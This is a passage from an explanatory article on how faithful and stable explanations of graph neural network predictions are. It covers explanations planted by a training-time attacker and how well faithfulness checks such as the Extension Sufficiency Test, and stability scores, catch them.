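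The attacker in these experiments controls the training, which is realistic for a company that sells predictions with explanations. But degenerate explanations also arose without an attacker, when the researchers used the ordinary losses with settings that favoured small explanations. SMGNN classified 87% of the digits correctly while marking background pixels as the explanation. In one run on RBGV, DIR marked the violet node for one class and about one blue node for the other.

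Not every model failed this way. GSAT marked the digits themselves, and SMGNN marked emotional words in the texts. The failures depend on the settings, since the researchers lowered the share of nodes that DIR keeps on RBGV from 50% to 1%. Still, the failures complicate the advice to make explanations more concise. Tai and colleagues found that too weak a size penalty leaves redundant edges. However, a penalty that is too strong can lead the model to encode its answer in a few irrelevant nodes.

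### Which checks catch them

Because the researchers planted these explanations, they knew them to be unfaithful and could test whether faithfulness metrics noticed. These are the percentages of GSAT's explanations that each metric rejected, so higher is better:

| Check | RBGV | Digits | Molecules | Texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the explanation | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Remove the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
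| Delete random edges elsewhere | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| Swap the rest with another graph's | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

The top row shows the ordinary sufficiency test, which 79% of the planted explanations on molecules passed. Every check except the last missed at least 85% of the planted explanations on some dataset. The 99% for swapping overstates how good that check is, because it also rejected 35–93% of the explanations that the researchers had designed to contain everything relevant. Their own metric, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), rejected at most 7% of those.

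EST puts back other parts of the graph in many combinations and records the largest change in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

$R$ is the explanation, $G$ is the whole graph, and $d$ is the difference between two predictions. When EST uses all combinations, it accepts prime implicants and rejects smaller explanations that merely reproduce the prediction. It would accept a single edge of the triangle under Rule A but reject it under Rule B.

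There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers tried 50 per graph, each time keeping every node that was not in the explanation with a probability of one half and then removing some of the edges. This probably explains why EST caught only half the cases on RBGV. If a graph has 60 red and 40 blue nodes, a random half of them has more blue than red only about 1.8% of the time, so the chance of finding at least one such case in 50 tries is about 60%. With 80 red and 20 blue nodes, it is practically zero. These figures assume that the model follows the counting rule exactly. EST rejected more explanations, up to about 65%, when the researchers allowed more tries.

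*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) studies a similar property that it also calls stability. It defines an explanation as stable if adding a few more features to it never, or only rarely, changes the prediction. The "rarely" version would be too lenient here. In the graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, 98% of random extensions leave the prediction unchanged, although the green node has nothing to do with the answer.

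EST can reject a faithful explanation because a partly restored graph is unlike anything in the training data. It also can't detect irrelevant nodes that an explanation includes along with the relevant ones. For example, after normal training, GSAT marked every word of the texts, and EST rejected none of those explanations.

### Comparing the explanation with the model's own changes

If an explanation may change only when the model's reasoning does, a stability score should take the model's internal state into account. The relative representation stability of Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues divides the change in the explanation $e$ by the change in the model's internal representation $\mathcal{L}$, such as an embedding:

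$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x} \right\rVert_p}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{\mathcal{L}_x - \mathcal{L}_{x'}}{\mathcal{L}_x} \right\rVert_p,\; \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The maximum is over small changes to the input that keep the predicted class the same, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A lower score means the explanation is more stable. There are two related scores. One divides by the change in the input, and the other by the change in the output before it is converted to a probability.

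Suppose two scores change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6). The relative changes are −0.5 and 2, which give a length of 2.06. If the embedding changes only slightly, from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2), the RRS is 20.6. If it changes from (1, 2) to (2, 6), the RRS is only 0.92, because the embedding also changed a lot.

This deals with the case where a model reaches the same prediction in a different way, but not with the constant mask. If the explanation never changes, the numerator is 0 and the RRS is 0, the best possible score, because the formula has no penalty for failing to change. PGExplainer would also do well almost automatically if the formula used absolute instead of relative changes, because its weights limit how much its scores can change when the embeddings change, however bad its rule is.

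Measuring relative change in graph explanations can also involve dividing by zero, because an explanation that consists of marked and unmarked edges has zeros for the unmarked ones. This problem doesn't arise in the published experiments, which use tables of data about people, such as credit records, and explainers that give each feature a score. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable method in those experiments, but the comparison doesn't include faithfulness.

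The result also depends on how the input is changed. According to *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), Pawlicki found that shuffling feature values disturbed explanations from SHAP, a widely used explainer, more than other kinds of noise did.

Reporting faithfulness alongside stability is simpler, and there is evidence that different methods can do best on each. Surrogate methods were the most stable and perturbation methods the most faithful, on average, across the node-classification datasets of Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju. But a weak faithfulness check adds little. On RBGV, the planted explanations would score very well on a stability test and on most of the older faithfulness metrics, so a user would need the result of a check like EST and the size of the explanation.

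### Reporting every sufficient explanation

If a molecule has two NO2 groups and either is enough for the prediction, an explainer could report both as alternatives. The list would stay the same from run to run, and it would shorten if a change to the molecule removed one of the groups. A change in the list would then mean the model's behaviour on that molecule had changed. The full list of prime implicants also separates Rule A from Rule B on the triangle, since it contains three single edges for one rule and three pairs of edges for the other.

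Such lists can be very long. If a model needs any 6 of 12 interchangeable groups, there are 924 sufficient combinations. The individual explanations can also be large, because Rule B needs enough edges to touch every node in the graph. Finding every explanation requires checking the model on every possible subgraph. A faster method would be to run GNNExplainer many times, discard the explanations that fail EST and list the distinct ones that remain, though it could miss some.

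A subgraph is the wrong form of explanation for some models. The rule "more blue nodes than red", for example, is short and the same for every graph. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues therefore propose a model with two channels, a self-interpretable GNN for patterns in the graph and a simple linear model for rules about node features. When the task was to decide whether red or blue nodes were more common, the model learned to use only the linear channel and classified nearly every graph correctly. Without that channel, its accuracy fell to 50%. On a task that required both a cycle and at least two red nodes, it used both channels.

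A rule like this can stay constant and still be informative, because it describes the model rather than one input. But it requires a new model, and it helps only if the linear channel can express part of the task. On the mutagenicity molecules, the combined models relied on the subgraph channel alone.
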